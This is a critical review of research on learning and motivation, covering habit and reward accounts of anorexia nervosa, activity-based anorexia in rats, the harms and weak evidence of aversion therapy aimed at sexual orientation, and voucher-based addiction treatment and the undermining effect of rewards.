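Many patients who want to recover still cannot change how they eat. Steinglass and Walsh (2016), in *Neurobiological model of the persistence of anorexia nervosa*, partly attribute this to the brain's habit systems. A person at first restricts food to lose weight. After enough repetition, a cue such as a full plate triggers refusal whether or not the person still wants to be thinner. If this account is right, food choices should depend more on the dorsal striatum, a region involved in automatic behaviour, and should change little when the person's values change.

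Foerde, Steinglass and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Mechanisms Supporting Maladaptive Food Choices in Anorexia Nervosa*, confirmed the part of this prediction about the brain. Patients engaged the dorsal striatum more than healthy people did while choosing food. According to Columbia University's *Eating Disorder Study Shows How the Brain Dictates Food Choices*, the patients with the largest differences in brain activity ate the fewest calories, but the researchers stressed that this was a correlation.

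The 2021 study tested whether treatment changed this pattern. Foerde and her colleagues scanned 24 women when they entered hospital and again after they reached a normal weight, about two months later. They also scanned 29 healthy women twice for comparison. Each woman rated 76 foods for healthiness and taste. She then chose between each food and one she had rated neutral, knowing that she would have to eat one of her choices as a snack.

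At admission, the patients' food choices were more closely linked to activity in the caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, than the healthy women's were. After treatment, the groups no longer differed significantly. The patients' average body mass index had risen from 16.3 to 20.5 and their psychological symptoms had improved, but they chose high-fat foods no more often than before. If caudate activity had been causing the restriction, their choices should have changed too. Patients with a larger fall in this activity tended to have a larger increase in high-fat choices, so the link may be real but weak. The original difference was also only just significant, so chance could account for some of its disappearance.

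Muratore and colleagues asked whether patients decide differently or just prefer different foods. Their 30 patients and 29 healthy participants rated how much they would like to eat each of 60 foods, then chose between pairs of them. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence about the two foods until it favours one strongly enough, so choices should take longer when the foods are close in value.

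The patients avoided fatty food, but they chose according to their own ratings as consistently as the healthy group did, and they slowed down for close decisions. The researchers had predicted that the groups would decide differently, but their behaviour did not support this prediction. Slower food choices went with more activity in the hippocampus in both groups, and with more activity in the striatum only in patients.

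This counts against a simple version of the habit account, in which patients refuse food automatically while still wanting it. They appeared to weigh the options and pick what they had said they preferred. However, the ratings combined everything that made a food appealing or unappealing, including fear of its calories, so years of repeated restriction could have produced them. Because of the pandemic, the study also had well under the planned 45 participants per group.

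Other tests of habit give mixed results. In a two-step task, a person's first choice usually leads to one of two further choices but occasionally leads to the other. When the unusual route ends in a reward, someone who plans will change their first choice next time, because the alternative leads to the rewarded place more often, while someone who simply repeats rewarded actions will make the same first choice again. Radzikowska and colleagues report that a group of 41 patients planned less than a group of 53 healthy people, both for food and for money.

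But a person can plan less without having stronger habits. Outcome devaluation tests habit more directly. Wierenga and colleagues cite such studies, in which neither ill nor recovered patients relied on habit more than healthy people did. These tasks use newly learned responses, so they may miss a habit that a person has formed around meals over many years.

### Whether food loses its appeal

Food itself might become less rewarding or even threatening. This account comes closest to a weakened drive. If it is right, patients should get less pleasure from tasting food. In one study in the review *When tasty becomes threatening* (Mundorf, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), 13 ill adolescents rated pictures of food as less pleasant than 10 healthy adolescents did. But patients might dislike a picture of a cake either because cake no longer appeals to them or because they fear gaining weight, and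 the ratings can't distinguish between the two.

Actual tastes are a better test. *Neural Processing of Disorder-Related Stimuli in Patients with Anorexia Nervosa* describes an experiment by Felicity Cowdrey and colleagues in which recovered patients found tastes as pleasant or unpleasant as healthy people did. But their brains responded more strongly in regions that process reward and aversion. Either these patients had never lost their pleasure in food, or it had returned with recovery.

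Other imaging results conflict. *Are Extremes of Consumption in Eating Disorders Related to an Altered Balance* reports that ill and recovered adults respond more than healthy people to signs of food but less to its taste. In studies cited by *Could Dopamine Agonists Aid in Drug Development for Anorexia Nervosa?*, recovered patients responded less to repeated tastes and more to tastes that came at random, so differences in predictability may explain some of the disagreement. Mundorf and colleagues conclude that the evidence on pleasure is mixed, with some studies finding it reduced and others fairly well preserved.

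### Stronger prediction errors

Brain scans can also measure a learner's response to surprise. Radzikowska and colleagues describe a study by Marisa DeGuzman and colleagues in which 21 patients aged 13 to 20 and 21 healthy participants of similar age played for money. When an outcome was worse than expected, the patients had a stronger response in the caudate than the healthy participants. When it was better than expected, they had a stronger response in the insula, a region that processes signals from the body. Patients with a higher signal in the caudate had worse treatment outcomes. Neither difference between the groups remained after the patients had regained weight.

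Another imaging study, *Association of Brain Reward Learning Response With Harm Avoidance*, used tastes and proposes a possible link between starvation and fear. It suggests that weight loss makes the dopamine system more sensitive, which should draw a person towards food. In someone determined to be thin, this stronger pull would cause anxiety, which would override the hypothalamic signals that normally start a meal. Anxiety would then act as a penalty for eating that increases with hunger, so a starving person could keep refusing food even if the drive to eat had not weakened. But the proposal rests on correlations, and the scanner does not measure dopamine directly.

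### Rats that run and starve

Rats can also starve when food is available, if they have a running wheel. In the 1960s, Aryeh Routtenberg and Andrew Kuznesof let rats get used to a wheel, then limited food to one session of one or two hours a day. The rats ran more and ate too little to make up for it. The procedure became known as activity-based anorexia. *Activity Based Anorexia as an Animal Model for Anorexia Nervosa*, a review by Schalla and Stengel (2019), included 102 publications.

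In *Activity-Based Anorexia Reduces Body Weight without Inducing a Separate Food Intake Microstructure*, female rats with a running wheel and 90 minutes of access to food a day lost 22% of their weight in two weeks. Both the schedule and the wheel contributed, since rats on the same schedule without a wheel lost less, and rats with a wheel and unlimited food gained weight. According to *The Utility of Animal Models for Studying the Metabo-Psychiatric Origins*, the procedure eventually kills the animals unless the experimenter steps in.

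The rats were still highly motivated to eat. They spent 71% of the 90-minute feeding period in meals, and they ate faster and took larger meals than rats with unlimited food. Their eating pattern closely resembled that of the hungry rats without a wheel. But they also spent some of the feeding period running. A strong competing activity and a short feeding time were enough to cause severe weight loss despite the rats' hunger.

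Activity-based anorexia reproduces some features of anorexia nervosa, including increased exercise during weight loss, a drop in body temperature and the loss of the female reproductive cycle. It does not reproduce the refusal of food that is available all day, and there is no reason to think that rats run because they fear becoming fat. The experimenter also imposes the diet. The procedure is therefore a better model of how exercise and restricted feeding can reinforce each other than of why a person begins to diet.

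### Causes, effects and inherited risk

Starvation can change how people learn, so a difference between ill and healthy people may be a result of anorexia rather than a cause. For example, Radzikowska and her colleagues list five studies in which ill patients chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. In three, patients were more willing to wait than healthy people were, and in two there was no difference. In one of those three, patients were retested after they had regained weight, and the difference had disappeared.

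Recovered patients are useful because they are no longer starving. The following studies of learning from feedback, all from the same review, include both ill and recovered people:

| People with anorexia | Healthy people | Main result in those with anorexia |
|---|---|---|
| 36 ill, mean age 16 | 36 | Learned faster from punishment |
| 42 ill, mean age 23 | 38 | Learned more slowly from feedback |
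| 21 ill, mean age 25 | 19 | Worse at learning to sort items into categories |
| 34 recovered, mean age 22 | 63 | Larger gap between learning from punishment and from reward |
| 19 recovered, mean age 30 | 35 | Learned a first rule faster but adapted worse when it changed |
| 25 recovered, mean age 24 | 32 | Adjusted their learning more when conditions became unstable |

The samples are small and the tasks differ, which may explain why ill adolescents and ill adults appear to have opposite problems. Wierenga and colleagues considered a wider set of studies and concluded that feedback learning is generally worse in people who are ill or have only recently regained weight, but not consistently worse after recovery. Poor learning is therefore more likely to result from the illness, or to help it persist, than to have caused it. They also report that some studies that tested learning when rules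 changed found no difference from healthy people.

Studies of recovered patients are still ambiguous, because people who recover may have differed from the start from those who stay ill, and because starvation may leave lasting effects. There is some evidence of such effects in rats. In *Adolescent female rats recovered from the activity‐based anorexia display blunted hedonic responding*, seven rats showed weaker signs of pleasure after going through the procedure and returning to unlimited food. These rats had not been selected for an unusual response to reward. A blunted response in a recovered patient could likewise result from starvation.

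Traits that appear before the illness are more likely to be causes. Kovacs and colleagues write that anxiety, perfectionism and a tendency to avoid harm typically come first, persist after patients regain weight, and also occur in close relatives who have never been ill. This pattern fits inherited risk, although relatives usually share a home as well as genes.

Genetic risk could work together with learning. Wierenga and her colleagues describe theories in which some people learn to restrict food more readily, apply what they learned to more foods, or find it harder to unlearn. For example, an inherited tendency to anxiety could make the relief from skipping a meal more rewarding. Such differences would explain why the same diet and the same compliments lead to anorexia in some people but not others. Susceptibility also varies in the rat procedure, where young animals and females lose weight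 more readily than older animals and males under the same conditions.

Inherited differences could also explain anorexia with little role for learning. If some people's appetite or metabolism responds abnormally to weight loss, they might keep losing weight even when it brings little reward or relief. Researchers could compare these explanations by following patients' younger sisters before any of them became ill. If the sisters who later developed anorexia were already less hungry than the others after missing a meal when the study began, that would suggest an inherited difference in appetite. If their hunger was normal but skipping meals calmed them more than it calmed the others, that would support the explanation that combines inherited anxiety with learning.

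## Aversion therapy and sexual orientation

From the 1950s to the 1980s, psychiatrists and psychologists used conditioning to try to stop people from being attracted to their own sex. Homosexuality is not a disorder, so there was nothing to treat. The American Psychological Association's *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009) calls same-sex attraction a normal and positive variation of human sexuality. The treatments also harmed people. They are relevant here because they were a sustained attempt to change a deep motive, and some clinicians tracked their patients' behaviour, bodily arousal and reported attraction.

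The best-known method was aversion therapy, which pairs something a person likes with pain or nausea. Clinicians also used it for alcoholism and gambling. *Lesbian and bisexual women's experiences of aversion therapy in England* (Spandler and Carr, 2022) traces its use on gay people from a few American cases in the 1920s and 1930s to large trials in Czechoslovakia in the 1950s, and then to Britain and other English-speaking countries. Its practitioners regarded homosexuality as faulty learning that a patient could unlearn. In reinforcement learning terms, they treated attraction as a learned value that new experience could overwrite.

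Many patients were under pressure to take part. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until Parliament partly legalised it in 1967, and some men accepted treatment to avoid prison. Women did not face that threat, but relatives or doctors pushed some of them into treatment. Even then, probably only a minority of clinicians used aversion therapy. In a survey from the early 1970s, most British behavioural psychologists said they would rather help gay people feel comfortable with their sexuality.

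### What the clinicians did

In drug-based aversion therapy, a clinician injected the patient with a drug that causes vomiting, such as apomorphine, and showed sexual pictures while the patient felt sick. Davison, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *An Inclusive History of LGBTQ+ Aversion Therapy*, describe a severe British case published in 1961. Doctors gave a 22-year-old injections every two hours for six days and allowed only fluids for the first two days. They were treating cross-dressing, so they used photographs of the patient in women's clothes. They abandoned the last four sessions after the patient developed a fever and high blood pressure and could no longer hold a conversation.

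Other clinicians used electric shocks. In the simplest procedure, the shock accompanied the picture regardless of how the patient responded, which is Pavlovian conditioning. The psychiatrist John Bancroft instead punished arousal. He measured each man's erectile response while the man looked at photographs of naked men and imagined sex with them, and gave a shock when a response occurred. According to the letter *Aversion therapy of homosexuality*, his patients had 30 to 40 sessions of at least an hour each.

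The psychologist Philip Feldman and the psychiatrist Malcolm MacCulloch developed a more elaborate method, anticipatory avoidance, at Crumpsall Hospital in Manchester. A woman who went through it in 1965 later described the procedure in an essay that Spandler and Carr quote:

1. A picture of a partly dressed woman appeared on a screen. (Men saw pictures of men.)
2. She might get a shock at once, get one after 30 seconds, or get none.
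3. By pressing a button, she could replace the picture with one of a man and avoid the shock.

In some versions, the patients' button stopped working. The woman found waiting for the shock more unpleasant than the shock itself.

Feldman and MacCulloch (1964), in *The application of anticipatory avoidance learning to the treatment of homosexuality*, chose avoidance training because it seemed the most resistant to extinction. Like the mice that kept running to their shelter, a patient who always removes the picture never learns that it has become safe.

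The method also paired pictures of the opposite sex with relief, which was meant to create attraction. "Aversion relief" relied on the same idea, with the end of the pain as the reward. Eroféeva's dogs had come to accept a shock that signalled food, but these clinicians wanted the end of a shock to create a new desire. Other clinicians used pleasure more directly. In orgasmic reconditioning, for example, a man masturbated to his usual fantasies and switched to thinking about women shortly before orgasm.

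### The Manchester results

MacCulloch and Feldman (1967), in *Aversion therapy in management of 43 homosexuals*, reported unusually good results. Of the 36 patients who completed treatment, 25 (58% of the 43 who started) had improved significantly. On the Kinsey scale, which runs from 0 for exclusively heterosexual to 6 for exclusively homosexual, fourteen of the 25 were now rated 0, nine were rated 1 and two were rated 2. MacCulloch and Feldman wrote that the results lasted through a one-year follow-up.

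The study had no comparison group of similar, untreated people, so it could not show how many patients would have reported the same change anyway. Some patients also had a strong reason to claim improvement. Burroway (2016), in *Today In History, 1967*, points out that 18 of the 43 were there under a court order. A Kinsey rating depends largely on what people say about their desires and experiences, and a man who had narrowly avoided prison might not admit that he was still attracted to men.

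Prior attraction to the opposite sex also makes the results harder to interpret. Feldman and MacCulloch distinguished patients who had never had heterosexual fantasies or relationships from those who had, and expected better results from the second group. Some people in that group might now call themselves bisexual. If a bisexual man stops seeing men and continues to see women, he has changed his behavior, but he may be as attracted to men as he was before.

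The woman who wrote the essay was one of the two women in the 1967 study. MacCulloch and Feldman reported that both had improved greatly and no longer had any homosexual fantasies, interest or activity. She took the clinicians' advice and continued to have relationships with men, with little success, and eventually came out as a lesbian. Her case shows that clinicians could misjudge a person's orientation from a good result at one year, though one case can't establish how many of the other reported successes were mistaken.

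In 1978 S. James found anticipatory avoidance less effective than desensitisation, which aimed to make men less anxious about sexual situations with women.

### Trials that measured arousal

Some researchers measured changes in penis size while men looked at pictures, to avoid relying on what patients told them. McConaghy (1969), in *Subjective and Penile Plethysmograph Responses Following Aversion-Relief and Apomorphine Aversion Therapy*, studied 40 men who spent a week in hospital in Sydney. They received either apomorphine or aversion relief, which used electric shocks, and he tested them two weeks and a year later. McConaghy, Proctor and Barr (1972) summarised the outcome: the men's homosexual drive had fallen, the evidence of increased heterosexual feeling was less consistent, and neither treatment worked significantly better than the other.

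The similar results for nausea and shock are surprising if the treatments worked by specific conditioning. Garcia's rats easily connected sickness with tastes and shock with sights and sounds, but seldom the other way round. If people have the same bias, nausea should be a poor way to make them dislike a picture, and shock should work better. A study of 40 men could have missed a modest difference, and people may not share the rats' bias. But something common to both treatments, such as the men's wish to change or their expectation of success, could also have produced much of the effect.

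Only one trial in the American Psychological Association's review could rule out other explanations for its results by comparing treated men with untreated ones. In 1974, B. A. Tanner gave shocks to eight men and kept another eight on a waiting list. Eight weeks later, the treated men showed less arousal to pictures of men in the laboratory, though not all of them had changed. They had sex with men as often as the untreated group did. They reported more fantasies about women and more frequent sex with women than before, but their measured arousal to women had not increased.

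In 1971 Birk and colleagues compared shocks with a milder form of conditioning, using groups that may have differed from the start. The men who received shocks reported a larger drop in sexual activity with other men, but few of the changes lasted. The table compares these trials with two by McConaghy's group, using the figures in the American Psychological Association's report:

| Trial | Men | Sex with men | Measured arousal to men | Reported attraction to men |
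|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birk and colleagues, 1971 | 18, of whom 8 received shocks | 2 of the 18 had avoided it at three years | Lower in 1 of the 8 in the long term | Lower in 5 of the 8 |
| Tanner, 1974 | 8 treated, 8 untreated | No difference between groups | Lower in the treated group | Not given |
| McConaghy and Barr, 1973 | 46 | 25% had reduced it at one year | Not given | Lower in about half |
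| McConaghy, 1976 | 157 | At one year, 50% had reduced it and another 25% reported none | Not given | Lower in about half at six months |

In Birk's trial, reported attraction changed more often than measured arousal. In Tanner's trial, arousal changed without any effect on sex with men. A clinician who recorded only one of these outcomes could easily have mistaken a change in it for a change in orientation. McConaghy's 1976 study compared four treatments with one another and had no untreated group, so its figures, which look more impressive, don't show how participants would have changed without treatment.

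Some small studies of other methods show the same gap between reports and measurements. After orgasmic reconditioning, all four men in a 1976 study by Conrad and Wincze said they were less attracted to men. Only one showed a measurable change, which was brief, and another became more aroused by pictures of men.

Physical measurements also have weaknesses. Some men do not respond to any picture in a laboratory, and others can suppress or deliberately produce a response. The American Psychological Association states that all the experiments used a gauge of penile circumference, which can be less reliable than a gauge of volume. But McConaghy and his colleagues describe measuring volume in the 1969 trial, so that statement can't be entirely right. McConaghy later questioned results obtained with the circumference gauge.

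### What the 2009 task force concluded

In 2007 the American Psychological Association appointed a task force to review attempts to change sexual orientation. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the task force examined 83 journal articles published between 1960 and 2007, most of them before 1978. The task force's own appendix lists 55 studies in its systematic review. The task force found only a handful of studies with designs strong enough to support conclusions about cause and effect, all published between 1969 and 1978.

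The task force concluded from these stronger studies that lasting change in sexual orientation was uncommon. Participants continued to be attracted to their own sex. A minority became less aroused by same-sex images, at least for a time, but few studies gave strong evidence that changes in the laboratory carried over into daily life. The treatments did little to create attraction to the opposite sex in people who had not felt it before, though they may have strengthened it in some who had.

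An earlier review by Adams and Sturgis, which the task force discusses, found that of 179 people in seven controlled studies, 34% became less aroused by their own sex and 18% had less sex with same-sex partners. In the weakest studies, 68% of 47 people became less aroused by their own sex. The difference suggests that much of the apparent success came from poor study design.

Missing patients made the results harder to trust. Callahan and Leitenberg enrolled 23 men in a study published in 1973. Seven refused treatment, two dropped out, and the researchers excluded eight whose initial responses were too inconsistent, which left six. If the men who leave are the ones who aren't improving, the success rate among the rest will rise even if the treatment does nothing.

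According to *Insufficient Evidence that Sexual Orientation Change* (2009), the American Psychological Association's press release about the report, some people had learned to ignore their attractions or not act on them. The studies did not establish who could do this, how long it lasted or how it affected their mental health. It was much less likely in people who had been attracted only to their own sex from the start. Ignoring an attraction changes how a person responds to it, and they would not need to learn to do this if the attraction had gone.

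The task force could not determine whether newer methods worked, because nobody had tested them rigorously. It also could not say how often treatment caused harm or predict who would be harmed. Nearly all the participants in the early studies were white men, so the results may not apply to women, young people or other ethnic groups.

### Later claims of success

Some clinicians in India reported high success rates with small groups of men who wanted to change. Kuruvilla (2010), in *Indian contribution to behavior therapy*, reviews three such studies:

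| Men | Treatment | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anticipatory avoidance, and desensitisation to contact with women | All 4 free of homosexual behaviour and interested in women after 5 to 10 months |
| 13 | Shock for homosexual imagery, positive conditioning for heterosexual imagery | 61% reported a change in orientation |
| 6 | Shock with homosexual fantasies, music with heterosexual ones, social skills training and supportive psychotherapy | 4 changed orientation |

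As Kuruvilla describes them, none of these studies compared treated men with untreated ones. The men received several treatments at once, so even a real improvement could have come from the social skills training or from becoming less anxious around women. In the study of 13 men, the best predictor of success was the patient's motivation to change. Motivation might make conditioning work better, but it would also make a man more likely to say he had changed and to act as if he had. Kuruvilla, who used behaviour therapy himself, criticises Indian research on it in general for neglecting control groups, random assignment and independent assessment.

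Most studies published in other countries since 1999 asked people who had already tried to change their sexual orientation to compare their current feelings with what they remembered feeling before. Researchers often recruited participants through religious groups and therapists who promoted such efforts. People who had failed to change were therefore less likely to take part, and participants had reason to exaggerate how much they had changed. These studies can describe how people interpret their experiences, but they can't show that treatment changed anyone's attractions.

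### The record of harm

Several early researchers recorded harm, though few set out to look for it. In McConaghy and Barr's trial of 46 men, two became severely depressed and four had milder depression. Another lost all sexual feeling and left the study. Bancroft judged that his treatment had harmed half of his patients. Their problems included depression, anxiety, impotence and thoughts of suicide. Other clinicians reported nightmares and stomach trouble, and one patient started to abuse alcohol and had to return to hospital.

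In *Case of homosexuality treated by aversion therapy*, James (1962) presented the treatment of a 40-year-old man as a cure, although he acknowledged that the follow-up had been comparatively short. During treatment, the man became so dehydrated that it had to be stopped for a time.

Clinical papers seldom included patients' own accounts. Spandler and Carr searched archives, anthologies and medical journals for women who had received aversion therapy in England, and found about ten. One of them, Maureen, was a teenager when her mother consented to the treatment against Maureen's will. For six weeks, the staff gave her shocks and drugs that made her vomit while she looked at pictures of women. She felt terrible for three months and could not bear to be near women, but she said the treatment did not make her like men.

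Janice was 20 when she had a breakdown in 1964 and told her psychiatrist about an affair with another patient. The psychiatrist informed her parents, and she too was forced to undergo treatment. Her account is so similar to Maureen's that Spandler and Carr considered whether the two women were the same person, but they think this unlikely. In 1967 three other women mentioned aversion therapy in a survey of gay and bisexual people who had received psychiatric treatment. All three were still attracted to women, although two said the treatment had been of some or great help.

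These accounts can't show how common harm was, because they come from people who chose to speak and whose words an archive kept. A woman who later lived as a heterosexual would be especially hard to find. But the accounts describe effects that a clinician could miss at a follow-up visit, particularly if the patient no longer trusted the clinic.

Staff have also described the work. King, Smith and Bartlett, in *Treatments of homosexuality in Britain since the 1950s*, interviewed 30 professionals and concluded that little evidence supported the treatments and that legal or social pressure may have coerced patients. Dickinson, Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses and subordination*, interviewed 15 nurses who had given such treatments, some of whom had believed their role was only to follow orders. In 2022 the University of Birmingham, which had employed Feldman and MacCulloch after their work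 in Manchester, published a report on its involvement and apologised.

### Why the attraction remained

One explanation is that attraction is not a learned value. If a man finds other men rewarding in themselves, a shock attaches a penalty to looking at them or approaching them, as in the earlier example about eating, without changing what makes them attractive. It also does not make women attractive to him, since lowering the value of one thing does not raise the value of another. This fits the finding that treatment rarely produced attraction to the opposite sex where none had existed.

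The survival of same-sex attraction is weaker evidence for this explanation than it may seem, because learned values can also survive extinction, as they did in Bouton's lever-pressing rats. Attraction learned early in life might persist in the same way. The failure to create new attractions is more informative, because a learned value should grow when something is repeatedly paired with pleasure or relief. But researchers tested such pairings mostly in small or uncontrolled studies, so this failure is only limited evidence against learning as the source of attraction. It is stronger evidence that this kind of conditioning can't readily change an adult's orientation, whatever its origin.

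Patients may also have blamed the shocks on the clinic rather than on other men. They would have been right, unlike the players in the pirate game, who kept losing points because they blamed the wrong planet. A patient could learn to fear the pictures in that room and still have no reason to fear a man he met in a bar. Tanner's trial fits this explanation well, since arousal fell in the laboratory while sex with men continued as before.

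Maureen's and Janice's cases do not fit the explanation that the learning was tied to the clinic. Both felt ill near women outside the treatment sessions, so their aversion had spread beyond the pictures and the apparatus, but it did not last. Janice said that her affair continued "once the treatment wore off", as a learned fear might fade through extinction when no more shocks or sickness follow. Researchers could have separated the two explanations by testing patients soon after treatment in an unfamiliar building, with no electrodes and a different experimenter. If arousal had returned at once, the learning was probably tied to the clinic, whereas extinction would better explain a return only over weeks of ordinary life.

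Patients also learned to hide their responses. Janice stopped telling the truth in her sessions. Telling a clinician that the treatment had worked could bring discharge from hospital, satisfy a court or end the shocks, so the procedure directly rewarded patients for saying they had changed. The same problem arose when researchers rewarded people for giving lower pain ratings. Hiding would explain why reports improved more than measurements in Birk's trial, though men who could control their arousal might have distorted the gauge readings as well. It also explains how clinicians could believe that attraction had gone, though not why it persisted.

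In McConaghy's 1969 trial, treatment reduced some patients' arousal to pictures of women as well as men. The American Psychological Association reports a similar drop in the 1972 trial among men who had responded to women beforehand, although elsewhere it says that trial found no change in response to women. A general loss of arousal is closer to a weakened drive than anything else in these studies, but it is not a change of orientation. It may not have been a weakened drive either, since fear and depression can suppress sexual response. To find out, researchers would have needed to follow these men until their distress had passed and check whether their desire returned.

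## Drug use and interest in a task after payments stop

Aversion therapists paired a desire with pain, whereas clinicians who treat addiction can pay people not to act on a desire. Payment is easier to study because researchers can stop it on a known date and compare what people do afterwards with what an unpaid group does. Psychologists have used the same design with activities people enjoy, such as solving puzzles. In those studies, payment seems to leave people less willing to do the activity once it stops than they were before it began.

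### Vouchers for clean urine samples

Contingency management is a treatment that rewards people for proof that they have met a goal, usually staying off a drug. According to *Contingency Management Interventions*, it combines frequent testing, a tangible reward whenever the person meets the goal, and no reward when they don't. The rewards are mostly vouchers for goods or chances to win prizes.

Stephen Higgins and colleagues tested vouchers with 40 cocaine-dependent adults in *Incentives improve outcome in outpatient behavioral treatment of cocaine dependence* (1994). All 40 had 24 weeks of counselling meant to build up work, friendships and pastimes that could compete with cocaine. A randomly chosen group also earned vouchers during the first 12 weeks.

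Patients gave three urine samples a week. The first cocaine-free sample earned a voucher worth $2.50, and each further clean sample in a row earned $1.25 more than the last. Three in a row earned a $10 bonus. After a positive or missing sample, the next voucher dropped to $2.50, but five clean samples in a row restored the earlier value. A patient whose samples were all clean would collect $997.50. A lapse cost more the longer a patient had stayed clean. A patient who lapsed after 20 clean samples would lose the $27.50 due that day and about $131 more over the next five samples, not counting bonuses.

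Patients in the voucher group stayed off cocaine continuously for an average of 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0 weeks in the other group. About 55% of the voucher group stayed off it for at least two months, compared with 15% of the other group. Both groups received the same treatment in weeks 13 to 24, and at week 24 the voucher group had still improved more on a standard scale of drug problems. But 75% of the voucher group completed the 24 weeks, compared with 40% of the other group. Patients who left couldn't supply clean samples, so some of the difference in recorded abstinence may reflect attendance.

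Higgins's group later tested whether the vouchers' effect came from the money or from having to stay abstinent to earn it. In a trial of 70 patients, published in 2000, one group earned vouchers for drug-free samples and the other received vouchers regardless of their results. The first group was abstinent more often during treatment and in the following year.

The voucher schedule also affects abstinence. Kirby, Marlowe and colleagues, in *Schedule of voucher delivery influences initiation of cocaine abstinence*, randomly assigned 90 patients to counselling alone or counselling with vouchers that started low and grew, and found that adding these vouchers made no difference. In a second experiment with 23 patients, those whose vouchers started high stayed abstinent for an average of 6.9 weeks, compared with 2.0 weeks on the original schedule. When vouchers start low, patients have to give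 up cocaine for a small reward at first, when they have no streak of abstinence to protect.

### What remains after the last voucher

Most evidence concerns the period when patients are still earning rewards. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* pooled trials with people taking medicines such as methadone. The effect size for abstinence from stimulants was d = 0.70, which means that about 76% of treated patients did better than the average patient in the comparison groups. For illicit opioids it was 0.58. Ainscough, McNeill and colleagues (2017), in *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction*, had found the treatment effective for cocaine but found no evidence that it worked for opiates alone, so the benefit for opioids is less certain. They also reported that evidence of long-term effects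 was lacking.

In 2021, Meredith Ginley and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 23 randomised trials that had tested for drugs up to a year after the rewards ended. The odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high after contingency management as after other treatments (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.44). If 30% of the comparison group were abstinent, about 34% of the treated group would be. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* treats such results as evidence of lasting benefit. That seems fair, especially as many of the comparison patients were receiving good treatment, but the benefit is small and the interval almost includes 1, which would mean no effect.

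It is less clear how long the payments should last. Ginley and her colleagues found better long-term abstinence after longer treatment. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which shorter treatments had larger effects, perhaps because the effects fade. Both findings could be true if patients respond less to vouchers over time but still benefit from the extra months without the drug.

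### Craving and old cues

A clean urine sample shows that a patient has not used cocaine recently, but the patient may still crave it strongly. Craving has to be measured separately, by asking people how much they want the drug or recording how they respond to reminders of it. The main outcomes of the 1994 trial were clean samples and attendance, so it can't show whether vouchers reduced craving.

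Cue-induced relapse happens when a person who has stopped using a drug encounters something they associate with it, such as a pipe or the street where they bought it, and starts again. Nilofar Vafaie and Hedy Kober combined 237 studies in 2022 and found that stronger craving, or a stronger reaction to drug cues, was associated with about twice the odds of later use or relapse. The link may not be causal, because people with more severe addictions may both crave more and relapse more.

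Drug cues can even have a stronger effect after a period of abstinence. In 2001, Jeffrey Grimm and colleagues let rats press a lever for cocaine, which came with a light and a tone. They then took the drug away for between one day and two months. Rats that had waited longer pressed more for the light and tone alone. In 2016, Muhammad Parvaz and colleagues compared 76 cocaine users who had been abstinent for between two days and a year. Those who had been abstinent longer reported less craving, but the brain's electrical response to pictures of cocaine was strongest in those who had abstained for between one and six months. The study compared different people at each stage, so those who managed a longer abstinence may have differed from the start. Even so, the result suggests that neither abstinence nor a low craving score is proof that old cues have lost their effect.

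Clinicians have tried to extinguish craving by showing patients drug equipment without letting them use the drug. Cynthia Conklin and Stephen Tiffany reviewed such treatments in 2002 and found no consistent evidence that they worked. One reason may be renewal, the return of an extinguished response in a different setting. A patient who learns in a clinic that a pipe no longer brings cocaine can still expect it from a pipe at a friend's flat. Vouchers may have an advantage because outpatients earn them while living at home, so they go without the drug around their usual cues and in the places where they might relapse.

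In the 1970s, Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam. Only about 5% became addicted again in their first year at home, and about 12% within three years. They had left the surroundings in which they used heroin, which is consistent with cues playing a large role. But they had also left a war and a cheap, plentiful supply of the drug, so the change of cues can't fully explain the low relapse rates.

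### Puzzles and felt-tip pens

In 1971 Edward Deci published three experiments, which grew out of his doctoral dissertation, on how payment affects people's interest in something they already enjoy. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) describe his method in *Beyond Reinforcement*. Twenty-four students came to three sessions on separate days and assembled three-dimensional puzzle pieces into given shapes. In the middle of each session the experimenter left for eight minutes, after telling the students they could do more puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked. An observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session half the students earned $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told them the money had run out.

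Deci reported these average times in the free period:

| Group | Before payment | During payment | After payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in session 2 | 248.2 seconds | 313.9 seconds | 198.5 seconds |
| Never paid | 213.9 seconds | 205.7 seconds | 241.8 seconds |

The paid students ended 49.7 seconds below their starting point, and the unpaid students ended 27.9 seconds above theirs. Lavorata's *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* presents the 77.6-second difference between these changes as a fall in motivation, but more than a third of it comes from the unpaid group's rise. The paid group also started higher, so it had further to fall. Ryan and his colleagues, two of whom work in the tradition that Deci founded, describe the result as only marginally significant and the study as much too small by modern standards.

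Deci's other two experiments were no more conclusive. He paid one team of student headline writers 50 cents a headline for three weeks, and afterwards their speed improved less than an unpaid team's. Each team had four people, so any difference between the teams could explain this, and writing speed doesn't necessarily reflect interest. In the last experiment, he praised students instead of paying them. Those he praised stayed interested in the puzzles, while the others' interest declined. Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, soon raised several methodological problems with Deci's work.

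Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a stronger test in 1973 with 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a "Good Player" certificate, with a gold seal and ribbon, for drawing. They gave others the same certificate as a surprise and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom among the other toys. Children who had expected the certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who had received nothing and 18.1% for those who had been surprised. The drop in interest therefore came from drawing in order to get a certificate, rather than from receiving one.

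Psychologists call this loss of interest the undermining effect, or overjustification. Deci's explanation is that people need to feel that they cause their own actions, and being paid makes them feel that the money is the cause. Lepper and his colleagues proposed that children infer their motives partly from their circumstances, so a child who drew for a certificate may conclude that drawing is something people do to get certificates.

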